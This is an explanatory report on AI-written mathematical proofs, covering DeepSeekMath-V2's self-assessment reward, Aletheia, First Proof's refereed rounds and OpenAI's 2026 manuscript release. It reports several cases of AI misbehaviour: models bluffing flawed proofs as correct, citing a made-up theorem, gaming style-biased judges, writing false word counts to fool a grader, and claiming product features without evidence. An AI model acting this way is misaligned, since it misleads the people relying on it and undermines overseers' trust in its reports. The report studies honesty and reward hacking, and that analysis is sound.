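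A judge that relies on style can improve on the first test but not the second. Most of the correct proofs in the first test came from Google's Gemini, while weak models tend to write wrong proofs that also look careless, with missing justifications. A judge that learns to reject careless writing will therefore score better on that test even if it can't follow the mathematics. Style is harder to exploit on the second test, because the same two models wrote all the solutions and each problem had equal numbers of right and wrong ones.

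Mahdavi and colleagues tested a simple rule based on superficial features on another set of human-marked proofs. It was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. The rule used only whether the problem mentioned a triangle and whether the text contained a certain formatting mark. Geometry proofs in the set were usually wrong, and the models that wrote more of the correct proofs also used the formatting mark.

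The final-answer test isn't a perfect measure of validity either. Some of the fall from 67% to 17% may be justified, because a strict judge should reject a proof that has a gap, even if its final answer is right. But if the judge had become better at finding the errors that lead to wrong answers, precision should have clearly risen.

A related problem appeared when QED-Nano's developers had the model mark and revise its own proofs on questions with known final answers. Its accuracy fell from 66% to 58%. Qu and colleagues explain that the procedure rejected solutions with reasonable shortcuts and replaced them with ones that looked more rigorous but were sometimes less accurate. The same procedure raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 62% to 70%, so the effect depended on the model.

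Style could also have affected QED-Nano's marks on proofs. The reader found its proofs well structured, explicit and easy to follow. These are real virtues, but a judge might reward them apart from correctness. The rise in correct final answers shows that more than style improved, but it doesn't show how much of the rise in proof marks came from style.

Marking schemes may reduce a judge's reliance on style, but the evidence is mixed. In Mahdavi and colleagues' tests, giving the untrained judge a scheme raised its precision from 39% to 61% on one set of 429 competition proofs, but only from 23% to 24% on a harder set of 204. Qu and colleagues did not report a training run without marking schemes, so it isn't clear whether the schemes kept QED-Nano from exploiting its judge. Beyond olympiad problems, *QEDBench* (2026) reports that AI judges differ systematically from experts on university-level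 proofs.

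## Rewarding a proof writer for admitting its errors

QED-Nano's reward depended only on its proofs, so it had little to gain by pointing out a gap in one. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues from the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a proof writer that also grades each of its own proofs and earns part of its reward for grading accurately, so it can gain by admitting an error. QED-Nano later imitated this model's proofs. Whether such training makes a model more honest depends on how far bluffing in a proof is evidence of dishonesty.

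### Mistakes, indifference and lies

A model bluffs when it presents a wrong proof as correct. The bluff is an honest mistake if the model also assesses the proof as correct, and a lie if it assesses the proof as wrong. The model may also present the proof as correct regardless of its assessment, an indifference to truth that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "bullshit". *The Polite Liar* (2025) explains that a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't need to.

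*The Polite Liar* argues that any process rewarded for seeming convincing, whether or not it is accurate, fits Frankfurt's description of bullshit. By that standard, a model trained only on acceptance is bullshitting even when its proofs are correct. But this argument is about the reward, which doesn't fully determine what the model learns. QED-Nano, for example, trained on a judge's marks and got better at mathematics.

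In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the model's behaviour instead. They compared what a model asserts with its "internal belief", by which they mean the probability it gives a statement when answering a multiple-choice question. Their index is

1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between that probability and whether the model asserts the statement. If r is near 1, the model asserts what it rates as likely, so its false statements are mostly honest mistakes. If r is near 0, its assertions have little to do with its assessment. If r is near −1, it systematically asserts the opposite of what it rates as likely.

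Liang and colleagues found that training shopping assistants for user satisfaction raised the index by 0.285. When a model had no information about a feature the customer wanted, the share of replies claiming that the product had it rose from 21% to 85%. When the model had information showing that the feature was missing or unsuitable, the share rose from 12% to 68%. The researchers conclude that the training weakened the models' tendency to report the facts more than it confused them about the facts.

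The index is hard to apply to proofs. A model trained to get its proofs accepted has no reason to call a good proof wrong, so a lying proof writer would call all its proofs correct, and so would an indifferent one. If the claim never varies, r can't be calculated. Distinguishing lying from indifference would require evidence that the model's assessment affects the proof in some other way, such as vaguer wording at exactly the steps the model rates as doubtful.

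Telling a lie from an honest mistake is easier, at least in principle. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) pressures a model to say something false, then asks about the same claim three times without pressure. If those answers consistently contradict the earlier statement, it counts as a lie. If the answers disagree with each other, the model counts as having no belief. For a proof, the equivalent would be to ask the model in a new conversation whether the proof it wrote is correct.

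However, a model that finds a flaw on a second reading may have missed it while writing. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report that a Google DeepMind model could recognize flaws it had overlooked once they separated the finished solution from the reasoning behind it and prompted the model to check. They suggest that training may have encouraged the model to guess or bluff, or that the long reasoning may have made a wrong solution look better supported than it was. In the second case, the model's original claim would be an honest mistake.

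### DeepSeek's reward for self-assessment

DeepSeekMath-V2 writes a proof, then a critique of the proof and a score. A score of 1 means the proof is complete and rigorous, 0.5 means it is sound overall but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 means it has a fatal error or a severe gap. A separate judge scores the proof on the same scale. The reward is

format × (0.76 × judge's score + 0.24 × self-assessment),

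where

self-assessment = (1 − |own score − judge's score|) × quality of the critique.

The format term is 1 if the output follows the required layout and 0 if it doesn't.

The quality term exists because of a problem in training the judge. Shao and colleagues first rewarded the judge for matching experts' scores, but it could match them while inventing flaws. They therefore had experts rate the judge's critiques and trained another model, the meta-verifier, to do the same. It scores a critique 0, 0.5 or 1, mainly by checking whether the flaws it names are real. The meta-verifier also rates the proof writer's critiques of its own work.

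Suppose a proof has a fatal gap and the judge gives it 0. If the writer also gives the proof 0 and correctly describes the gap, the writer earns 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 × 1 = 0.24. If the writer declares the proof correct, its score differs from the judge's by 1, so it earns nothing. It also earns nothing if it gives the proof 0 but describes only flaws that don't exist. The table shows the reward for each combination of scores when the critique gets full marks for quality.

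| Judge's score | Writer gives itself 1 | Writer gives itself 0.5 | Writer gives itself 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

For any given proof, the writer gets the highest reward when its own score matches the judge's. The incentive is weaker for minor errors, where accurately admitting them adds only 0.12. That gain disappears if the critique names one real flaw and one imaginary one, because its quality score then drops to 0.5 and the total reward falls to 0.50, the same as for calling the proof flawless. A critique that finds no errors avoids this loss, because the meta-verifier is instructed to treat it as reasonable even if the proof has obvious errors. The penalty for overclaiming therefore comes from the judge's score.

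The 0.24 also works like the admission reward discussed earlier. An attempt with a 10% chance of full marks and a 90% chance of 0 earns 0.10 on average if the writer can't see anything wrong with it and calls it correct. The writer would earn more by leaving a crucial step open and saying so. But if it can identify the flaws in its attempts, it loses nothing by trying, because the judge scores the proof separately from the self-assessment.

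In the instructions to the writer, the worst response is a wrong solution accompanied by a lie that it is correct, or by a claim of correctness "without careful error checking". The reward can't distinguish a lie from indifference or an honest mistake, since all three produce a wrong proof with a score of 1 and earn 0 if the judge catches the error.

### Self-assessment before and after the reward

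Before adding this reward, Shao and colleagues found that the writer tended to call its proofs correct even when the judge easily found flaws in them. They don't report how often this happened.

Most of their evidence from after training comes from 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 IMO. The model made 32 separate attempts at each problem and revised each attempt up to seven times, stopping early if it gave itself full marks. For each problem, the researchers picked the attempt the model had scored highest. The judge read each proof 32 times, and by majority verdict the chosen proofs did significantly better than the average attempt. More rounds of revision also raised the average.

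The self-scores therefore help predict how the judge will score a proof. But Shao and colleagues don't give a rate of agreement between the self-scores and the judge's scores, and we can't infer one from a good ranking. A writer could give full marks to many flawed proofs and still choose well, as long as it gave full marks to good proofs more often. The most useful missing figure is the share of proofs with a self-score of 1 that the judge, or preferably an expert, would score 0.

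Experts did check the highest-scoring proofs from a larger search on three competitions. They judged the proofs complete for five of six problems from the 2025 IMO and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. Shao and colleagues report that when the model did not fully solve a problem, it typically identified the real flaws in its proofs. This is the most direct evidence that the model's admissions are accurate, but it comes from only four problems.

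It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the new reward. In each round of training, the proof writer starts as a copy of the current judge, which has already learned to find flaws. Shao and colleagues don't compare the final model with one trained the same way but without the reward for self-assessment.

### How Aletheia withholds answers

Google DeepMind's mathematics system Aletheia has a built-in rule for admitting failure. It uses Gemini models as a generator that writes a solution, a verifier that checks it and a reviser that changes it if necessary. The cycle repeats until the verifier approves a solution, and the system admits failure if it reaches a limit on attempts first. Feng and colleagues suspect that many mathematicians, who have little time for checking, would accept a system that solves fewer problems in exchange for greater accuracy.

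In February 2026, Google DeepMind ran two versions of Aletheia on First Proof, a set of ten research questions with unpublished solutions. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung et al., 2026) describes an additional check. Gemini 3 Deep Think labelled each solution correct, fixable or wrong, and rewrote the fixable ones. For four of the ten problems, neither version submitted an answer. In one case the additional check had removed a wrong solution. In the others, Aletheia either returned "No solution found" or ran out of time. The paper doesn't report which happened on which problem, and running out of time is little evidence of whether the model could assess its own work.

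Both versions submitted proofs for the other six problems. By majority view, the experts judged nine of the 12 proofs correct, four from one version and five from the other. The nine include a proof of Problem 8 that two of seven experts considered incomplete. Of the three failures, one had a critical error, one lacked necessary detail and one relied on an outdated definition. Each problem had at least one correct proof, so the headline result is six out of six. But that result counts only the better of two answers to each problem, and the team used its own expertise to choose between them. For a user with one answer and no expert to consult, the success rate would be closer to nine in 12.

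The critical error was in a proof of Problem 7. The proof assumed that if a symmetry swaps the points of a shape in pairs and leaves none fixed, then the shape's Euler characteristic, a number describing its overall structure, must be even. This requires finiteness conditions that the proof did not establish. The official comments on the problem mention the same fallacy, so it is a natural mistake, but that doesn't show how the model itself assessed the step. The error remained after the additional check labelled the proof fixable and rewrote it.

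Problem 7 also took about ten times as much computation as Aletheia had previously needed for any solution, partly because it took more rounds to produce a proof the verifier approved. Revising until the verifier approves gives it more chances to approve a wrong proof, even without any training. Suppose a verifier has an independent 5% chance of approving each wrong proof. If the generator produces ten wrong proofs in a row, the chance that the verifier approves at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A limit on attempts therefore affects how strongly an approval suggests that a proof is correct.

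The reliability of Aletheia's answers also depends heavily on the problems. It answered 29 of 30 olympiad-level problems and scored 96% on those 29. On a set of doctoral-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% and got more than 82% of those right. An earlier version did much worse on 700 Erdős problems. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that it returned 212 candidate solutions. Mathematicians could clearly mark 200 of them as correct or incorrect, and 137 of these (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed. Most of what Aletheia submitted was therefore wrong even though it had withheld answers to 70% of the problems, which matches the earlier calculation for hard problems.

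Of the 63 technically correct solutions, 50 did not address the question Erdős meant to ask. Some of the published problem statements were faulty, but Feng and colleagues also report that Aletheia tends to interpret an ambiguous question in whichever way is easiest to answer. Checking that the argument is valid wouldn't catch this. A model's report that its proof has no errors could be accurate and still mislead a reader about whether the model solved the problem.

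### Whether accurate self-grading amounts to honesty

Calibration means that stated confidence matches how often the writer is right, so about 60% of the proofs it gives a 60% chance of being correct are correct. DeepSeek's reward doesn't encourage this. Suppose the writer estimates a 60% chance that the judge will score a proof 1 and a 40% chance of 0. Leaving aside the critique's quality, giving itself 1 earns 0.6 of the self-assessment reward on average, 0.5 earns 0.5, and 0 earns 0.4, so the writer does best by claiming full marks and hiding its doubt. If the formula used the square of the difference between the scores, a self-score of 0.5 would earn 0.75 on average and be the best of the three.

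Even a perfectly calibrated self-score could be a prediction of the judge's verdict. Suppose the judge rejects 90 of 100 flawed proofs and accepts the other 10. A writer that reports every flaw gives itself 0 on all 100 and agrees with the judge 90% of the time. A writer that predicts the judge's verdicts gives itself 0 on the 90 and 1 on the other 10. It always agrees with the judge and earns more reward, although it falsely claims that 10 proofs are correct.

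Under the reward formula, the writer does best by predicting the judge's score, however much weight self-assessment gets. Suppose the judge has a chance q of giving a flawed proof full marks and otherwise gives it 0. Claiming that the proof is correct then earns, on average, a fraction q of the self-assessment reward, while admitting the flaw earns 1 − q. Admitting the flaw therefore earns more only when the judge is more likely than not to catch it. If the writer points out a real flaw that the judge has missed, the self-assessment reward is zero because the writer's score differs from the judge's, even if the meta-verifier confirms the flaw.

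Shao and colleagues similarly say they want the writer to evaluate proofs as the judge does, and that their method makes the model "explicitly aware of its reward function". This is a sensible way to get better proofs, because a writer that can anticipate a good judge's objections can fix the flaws before submitting. But it is weaker evidence that the writer is honest, because the judge's final scores can't show how the writer grades proofs that the judge misgrades.

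The reward could also change what the model assesses as correct, not only what it reports. Since the writer starts as a copy of the judge, the two probably share some blind spots, which training would reinforce. If so, the false claims on the ten accepted proofs would be honest mistakes. Asking the model again without pressure, as in the MASK benchmark, would produce the same answer and reveal no lie. The reader would still have a wrong proof with a favourable self-assessment.

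A better test would use proofs that experts have found to be flawed but that the judge reliably accepts. If the writer gave these proofs low scores, its scores would reflect something other than the judge's verdict. Researchers could also tell the writer that a more lenient judge will grade the proof, or add phrases to the proof that are known to sway the judge, and see whether the writer's self-scores rise when the mathematics hasn't changed. Shao and colleagues report no test of this kind.

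Judges also reject correct proofs. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a checking system that failed in three runs to validate Aletheia's correct proof of Problem 7. Specialists customarily assume something about the objects in this problem that isn't true in general, and the system often stalls on unstated conventions like this one. A writer rewarded for agreeing with such a judge would learn to report flaws that its proofs don't have.

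Developers can avoid much of this by replacing the judge's verdict with reliable labels where they exist. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) rewards a model when its verdict on its own solution matches a label derived from a reference answer. For proofs, experts or formal checking would have to provide the labels, at least for a sample.

OpenAI's experiments with "confessions" suggest another way to reduce the problem. After finishing a task, a model reports whether it followed its instructions. According to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest*, the reward for this report depends only on its honesty, and nothing the model confesses lowers its reward for the task. OpenAI researchers quoted by Willison (2026) compare this scheme to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in for a reward and keep what it earned from the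 misbehaviour.

DeepSeek's writer also keeps its proof score after an admission. The difference is that the confession judge assesses the report itself, so the judge can use the information in the report. If the judge can confirm a flaw once the model points it out, an honest admission earns the full reward, while staying silent earns it only if the judge misses the flaw. Honesty then earns at least as much reward as silence, even if the judge misses most flaws on its own.

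In one of these experiments, the same weak model judged both the answers and the confessions. The task had word-count requirements, and the model being trained learned to fool the judge by labelling its text with false word counts. The judge became worse at detecting these violations during training, but according to OpenAI, the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%. So a model trained against a fallible judge can learn to confess accurately even while its answers exploit that judge.

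OpenAI reports that, across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, there was a 4.4% chance that the model broke its instructions and did not confess. The share of violations that went unconfessed can't be worked out from this figure alone, because it also depends on how often the model misbehaved. Confessions about word counts are also especially easy to check, since a judge can count the words. Admissions about research proofs can be much harder to check. The seven experts who read Aletheia's proof of Problem 8 could not agree on whether its missing details made it incomplete.

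## Mathematicians judging AI proofs of unpublished problems

First Proof is a continuing project run by academic mathematicians. It held rounds in February, June and October 2026, and Aletheia withheld four answers in the first. AI systems can't look up the solutions because they are unpublished, and specialists read the results. These specialists are much better judges than a small language model or a contractor with 45 seconds per solution.

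### Ten confident proofs, two of them correct

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten lemmas, minor theorems used to prove larger ones, and gave anyone a week to prove them. Each had a human proof of at most five pages. The organisers had already tried the problems on publicly available models. *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the models produced confident proofs of all ten, but only the proofs of Problems 9 and 10 were correct. A nearly identical proof of Problem 9 turned out to exist already. The mathematician who set Problem 1 had a sketch of a proof on their website, but the models failed to fill in the gaps.

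OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the same problems and posted attempts at all ten on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he and his colleagues believed six had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) put the number at five or more and withdrew the company's earlier claim that its proof of Problem 2 was probably right. OpenAI had changed its mind after reading the organisers' official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

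So OpenAI had accepted a wrong proof, even with experts to consult. For some problems, it posted the best of a few attempts, as judged by people, and for some it asked the model to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented. Human selection can leave in the errors that people miss, though OpenAI doesn't say whether it chose the Problem 2 proof from several attempts.

Howlett describes most of the other submissions as "very convincing nonsense", and experts began to question several credible-looking proofs almost as soon as the organisers released the solutions. Aletheia and OpenAI's model together seem to have solved up to eight of the ten problems at least partially. But the mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, said that AI models had also produced thousands of pages of garbage.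 They cited published results as if they were stronger than they are, or made a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Litt called the models "not very honest", though the published accounts don't mention anyone separately asking the models whether they rated their own proofs as correct.

Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said they had learned from the round how difficult such proofs are to check. Some contained mistakes that, in his view, no one who knew what the words meant would make. A referee who looks for the usual human mistakes can therefore miss them. The February round had no formal grading, only an online discussion, and Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet.

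### How the June referees graded

For the June round, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited 30 specialists as referees. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the procedure. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. The editors replaced the systems' names with random animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, so the referees didn't know which system had written a proof. Two or three referees then read each one and gave it one of four grades:

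- **Essentially flawless:** any remaining disagreement is about style.
- **Minor revisions:** the proof has a few errors that are easy to correct.
- **Major revisions:** the strategy may work, but carrying it out needs significant further work.
- **Reject:** the strategy has no clear way of being saved.

The boundary between minor and major revisions matters most, because the first two grades count as a pass. The editors told referees who were unsure to imagine handing the error to a mathematician in the field. If they would trust that person's correction without reading it, the revision was minor. The editors also said that a comprehensible and correct proof should never get less than "minor revisions", however badly written it was. Feng and colleagues had used a similar standard for Aletheia in February, counting a proof as correct if a journal could publish it after minor revisions.

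Three of the four systems were harnesses, meaning software that calls a language model many times and has it check and improve its own work. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) both relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro. Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro without a harness. The editors combined the referees' reports into one verdict per proof.

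| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Passed | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| UCLA harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 of 10 | about $1,014 |

ProofCouncil submitted nothing for Problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors, and technical faults also disrupted Momus. Of the 39 submissions, 17 passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing proof.

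These rates don't apply to research mathematics in general. The organisers wanted problems that standard methods would not solve, and first tested candidate problems on several models, including a less powerful version of GPT-5.5. None of those models solved any of the ten problems the organisers kept.

### How often the systems admitted failure

The editors' summaries also give a rough idea of how many of the 22 failed submissions were bluffs. In four submissions, the system clearly stated that its proof was incomplete. Two more were ambiguous, such as one that first announced a partial solution but then mostly read like a complete one. The summaries mention no admission in the other 16, though they may have left some out.

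Momus wrote both of the ambiguous submissions and two of the four clear admissions. Its developers say a fault caused the harness to insert disclaimers into some outputs, so some of these may not have come from the language model.

None of the summaries of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's five failures mentions the model admitting defeat. But OpenAI had instructed it to work very hard and not to return until it had a complete proof, so these failures are weak evidence of what it would have written if allowed to stop. Harnesses can add similar pressure. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, a basic language model faced with an unsolved problem tends either to call it too hard or to invent something, and developers use other models to check the work and push it to continue. In cases where the model would otherwise have admitted defeat, this may sometimes lead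 it to a correct proof and sometimes lead it to bluff.

In June, the editors gave ProofCouncil no credit for stating clearly that it had not proved the result in Problem 4, though it had made some real progress. They rejected its submission, as they did ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's on the same problem, which relied on an invented theorem.

In October, First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, with zero for no submission, and that a proof counted as correct if it scored 0.5 or above. If every proof scored either 1 or −1, submitting would raise a system's expected score only when its proof had more than a 50% chance of being correct.

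Siege, a system from Anthropic built on Claude Opus 5.5, declined five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra submitted ten proofs and got seven right. Declining half the problems therefore didn't make Siege's answers more reliable than GPT-6 Astra's, but the systems use different models and five answers is a small sample. ProofCouncil, now running mainly on newer OpenAI models, got nine right. Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, got none right, and First Proof reports major errors in every proof Humanize submitted. Penalties don't help if a system can't tell which of its proofs are wrong, or if nothing in its design makes it respond to penalties.

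### Where specialists disagree

The June referees seem to have agreed most of the time. The editors' summaries show the referees' positions on 24 of the 39 submissions; the other 15 summaries give the editors' verdict but not each referee's grade. On 22 of the 24, all the referees who made a recommendation chose the same grade. On another, one referee called the proof flawless and a second asked for minor revisions. On the last, the referees debated whether to reject the proof or return it for major revisions. Neither disagreement was about whether the proof should pass.

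Studies of proofs written by people have found much less agreement. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos, Weber and Alcock asked more than a hundred research mathematicians whether a short argument from undergraduate calculus was a valid proof (*On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, 2013). They disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. Most who accepted it did not change their minds after seeing an objection other mathematicians had raised.

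The calculus readers seem to have disagreed because they had different standards for what a proof may leave out or assume. If the disagreement had come from overlooking an error, pointing out the error should have settled it, as sometimes happens even with very surprising claims. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, recall that in 2011 a mathematician named Nelson claimed to have shown that the standard axioms of arithmetic contradict each other. When others pointed out a subtle flaw, he readily accepted it and withdrew the claim.

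First Proof's rules removed much of this kind of disagreement by setting the standard a proof had to meet. The referees also worked in the same place and could ask each other mathematical questions, though the editors told them to make their own judgements. Many of the failed proofs were so far from correct that they would have failed under any reasonable standard.

It is still difficult to judge how serious a gap in a proof is when the missing statement is probably true but nobody has proved it. Referees had to decide this in the debate over ProofCouncil's proof of Problem 8, which depended on a claim that ProofCouncil described as known. One of its citations covered only a special case and another was irrelevant, and the referees concluded that the claim was not in the literature at all. They thought it was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a way to prove it.

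First Proof has no independent measure of correctness for most submissions, and referees can agree and still be wrong. A wrong proof that convinced all of its readers would have counted as a pass, so the results can't give the specialists' false-positive rate. Some wrong proofs were easier to identify because the organisers knew the answer to the question. On Problems 1 and 8, for example, Momus tried to prove false statements.

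### Three errors from the reports

Problem 4 concerns ways of mapping one four-dimensional box onto another without increasing the area of any surface inside it. The task was to prove a limit on the sizes of the boxes. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and quickly deduced the result. It attributed the theorem to a numbered proposition in an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had also set the problem, but the paper contains no such theorem. The deduction was valid, so a reader who checked the logic and trusted the citation would have found nothing wrong. All three referees noticed that the theorem was made up.

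Problem 5 was about an equation for a quantity that spreads out like heat while random noise keeps disturbing it. The question was whether such a system can have more than one equilibrium, meaning a long-run pattern of behaviour that persists once reached. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed to have a complete proof that it cannot. The proof applied a published result to every state of the system, but the result holds only for "almost every" state.

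To a mathematician, "almost every" means that the exceptions have zero probability. For example, a number picked at random between 0 and 1 could be exactly one half, but the probability of that is zero. Such exceptions are often harmless, but they matter here because a second equilibrium could consist entirely of states that the first has zero probability of reaching. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate. The submission called the stronger claim the "key point" but supported it with a citation, which hid the fact that nobody had proved it.

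Problem 3 is easier to state. Several coins have a total weight of 1, and each lands heads with probability p. On average, the coins that land heads weigh p in total. For which values of p is there at least a probability p that they weigh p or more, however the weight is divided among the coins?

The UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both based their answers on two lemmas that they presented as following from published work. The referees could not find the lemmas in the cited sources and constructed a counterexample to UCLA's version of one of them. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's version of that lemma was very close to an open conjecture. The two systems used the same underlying model, so this looks like a repeated error that the harness's extra checking failed to remove.

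The mathematicians who posed the problem had answered only part of it. They suspected that proving the inequality for every p up to 1/3 might be as hard as solving a conjecture that was almost 40 years old. ProofCouncil proved the inequality only for certain values of p, some of them apparently new, and showed where the inequality fails. Its submission passed, while the two that claimed to cover the whole range failed. A specialist would have been suspicious of those two before reading the details because they claimed so much.

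### The smell of a proof

Klowden and Tao call an expert's first impression of a proof its "smell", by analogy with "code smell", programmers' term for surface signs that a program has deeper problems. Experienced mathematicians form this impression, perhaps subconsciously, well before checking the individual steps. A proof smells better if it explains why the result is true, makes clear which steps are key, and resembles arguments that have succeeded before. Mathematicians often do little further checking if the result is plausible, but are very sceptical if it is surprising.

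Judging a proof by its smell is a sensible way to use limited time. If a proof has a clear strategy for its main difficulty, a wrong sign in one calculation can probably be fixed. Mathematicians with good intuition tend to write largely correct proofs, while those without it tend to leave superficial signs of trouble. Smell matters more as proofs get longer, since papers in some fields now routinely exceed a hundred pages and referees don't always check every line.

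Some warning signs are in the mathematics rather than the writing. On the first page of its attempt at Problem 4, Momus stated two inequalities that can't hold for boxes of every size. A referee noticed that multiplying every length in both boxes by c multiplies one side of each inequality by c⁴ and the other by c⁵. Doubling the lengths, for example, makes one side 16 times larger and the other 32 times larger. An expert can see this problem without reading the rest of the argument.

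Fluent writing is much weaker evidence that a proof is correct when a language model wrote it. Writing a proof well used to take the same skill as getting the steps right, but a model can write well without that skill. Klowden and Tao point out that models learn to produce text that looks as much as possible like correct human proofs, so their work can look flawless and still contain elementary mistakes.

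The June proofs were not always both readable and correct. The referees found ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's attempt at Problem 8 generally lucid and readable, but it lacked the most crucial step. UCLA's solution to Problem 7 was correct, but the referees agreed that it was too poorly written to meet publication standards. One referee said that a correct proof of Problem 6 by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had its conceptual underpinnings "stripped out". Klowden and Tao call a proof "odorless" when it is technically correct but gives little insight, and they expect models trained only for formal correctness to produce such proofs.

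In October, the referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, but about a third of its proofs had negative average scores for exposition.

Good writing and good mathematics still sometimes went together. One referee called ProofCouncil's flawless solution to Problem 7 the closest to something a mathematician might write, and Momus, the weakest system, often wrote sentences that the referees could not follow. First impressions are some evidence of whether a proof is correct, but much weaker evidence than a reader used to human authors might expect.

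As a hypothetical example, suppose that half of 100 manuscripts are correct, and that 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones are well written. A reader who sets aside the badly written manuscripts has 50 left to check, and 40 of those are correct. If 90% of both kinds are well written, the reader has 90 left to check, and only 45 are correct. The work has almost doubled, and the quality of the writing no longer helps to tell correct proofs from wrong ones.

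Checking AI proofs already costs more than producing them. Thirty referees spent two days on 39 submissions, about a day and a half of expert time each, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote all ten of its proofs for $117. Lauren Williams, another organiser, called grading such work "painful, thankless". First Proof gave its referees modest research funding, but most checking of AI mathematics has no such support. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, written to protest an AI mathematics event in October 2026, complains that mathematicians get neither pay nor credit for verifying or discrediting the results that AI companies announce.

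Abouzaid and colleagues report that AI proofs tended to treat routine parts in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest steps, often with a phrase like "standard arguments" or a citation that didn't contain the claimed result. Referees who know this can start with the hardest step and look up whatever the proof cites there. Some failures are harder to spot. Johannes Schmitt, one of ProofCouncil's developers, said in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) that on some of the unsolved problems the systems had the right overall approach but did not get all the details to work.

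The new signs may also stop working if developers train against them. None of the June systems had trained on these referees' verdicts, because the referees read the proofs only after the systems had finished. The June results therefore measure how convincing wrong proofs are when nobody has optimized them to convince these specialists. A model rewarded for passing such reviews might learn to write a long, detailed passage at the hardest step without closing the gap. Or it might learn to solve more problems, since specialists are much harder to fool than the judges in the training experiments.

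## OpenAI's 2026 proofs and the share checked by computer

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 open mathematical problems. Grading the whole release would take one person about 1,100 working days at the pace of First Proof's June referees. For part of the release, OpenAI also supplied Lean proofs, which a computer can check without a referee.

The French news site Actu Alt Plus, in *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA* (2026), counts 719 main results after the first day's withdrawals. Lean proofs were available for 300 of them (42%), and readers had to check the other 419. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, count only 162 machine-verified papers. They may be counting problems rather than results, since 162 is about 44% of the 372 problems, which is close to the 42% above.

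In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises to add more Lean proofs as it obtains them. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which catalogues part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that some results without Lean proofs "could have issues".

### Errors found on the first day

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error. Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two had taken from that paper. OpenAI also corrected 14 other manuscripts by repairing proofs, fixing statements and clarifying assumptions. The latest published count in its revision history, from 10 October, is 17 affected manuscripts, or 2.4% of the release.

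Ten of the 17 belong to two groups of related papers, so there were probably fewer than 17 separate mistakes. But an error in one result can also spread to every paper that relies on it. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a 62-page proof about whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release.

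The withdrawn papers seem to come from the part of the release without Lean proofs. A sign error that breaks an argument should also make a Lean version of it fail, and Actu Alt Plus explains that the error was missed because Lean proofs covered only part of the release. Published accounts don't give the number of the 14 corrected papers that had Lean proofs. Some may have had them, because a Lean proof can be correct while the paper's prose misstates the theorem or omits an assumption.

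### Ten results with Lean proofs

OpenAI had announced ten other results on 1 August, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. All ten have Lean proofs. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the main files contain no "sorry", the keyword that lets a Lean user skip part of a proof.

*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of these results, collected by late August. The 10 September version reports that no confirmed substantive error in any main result remains in those assessments.

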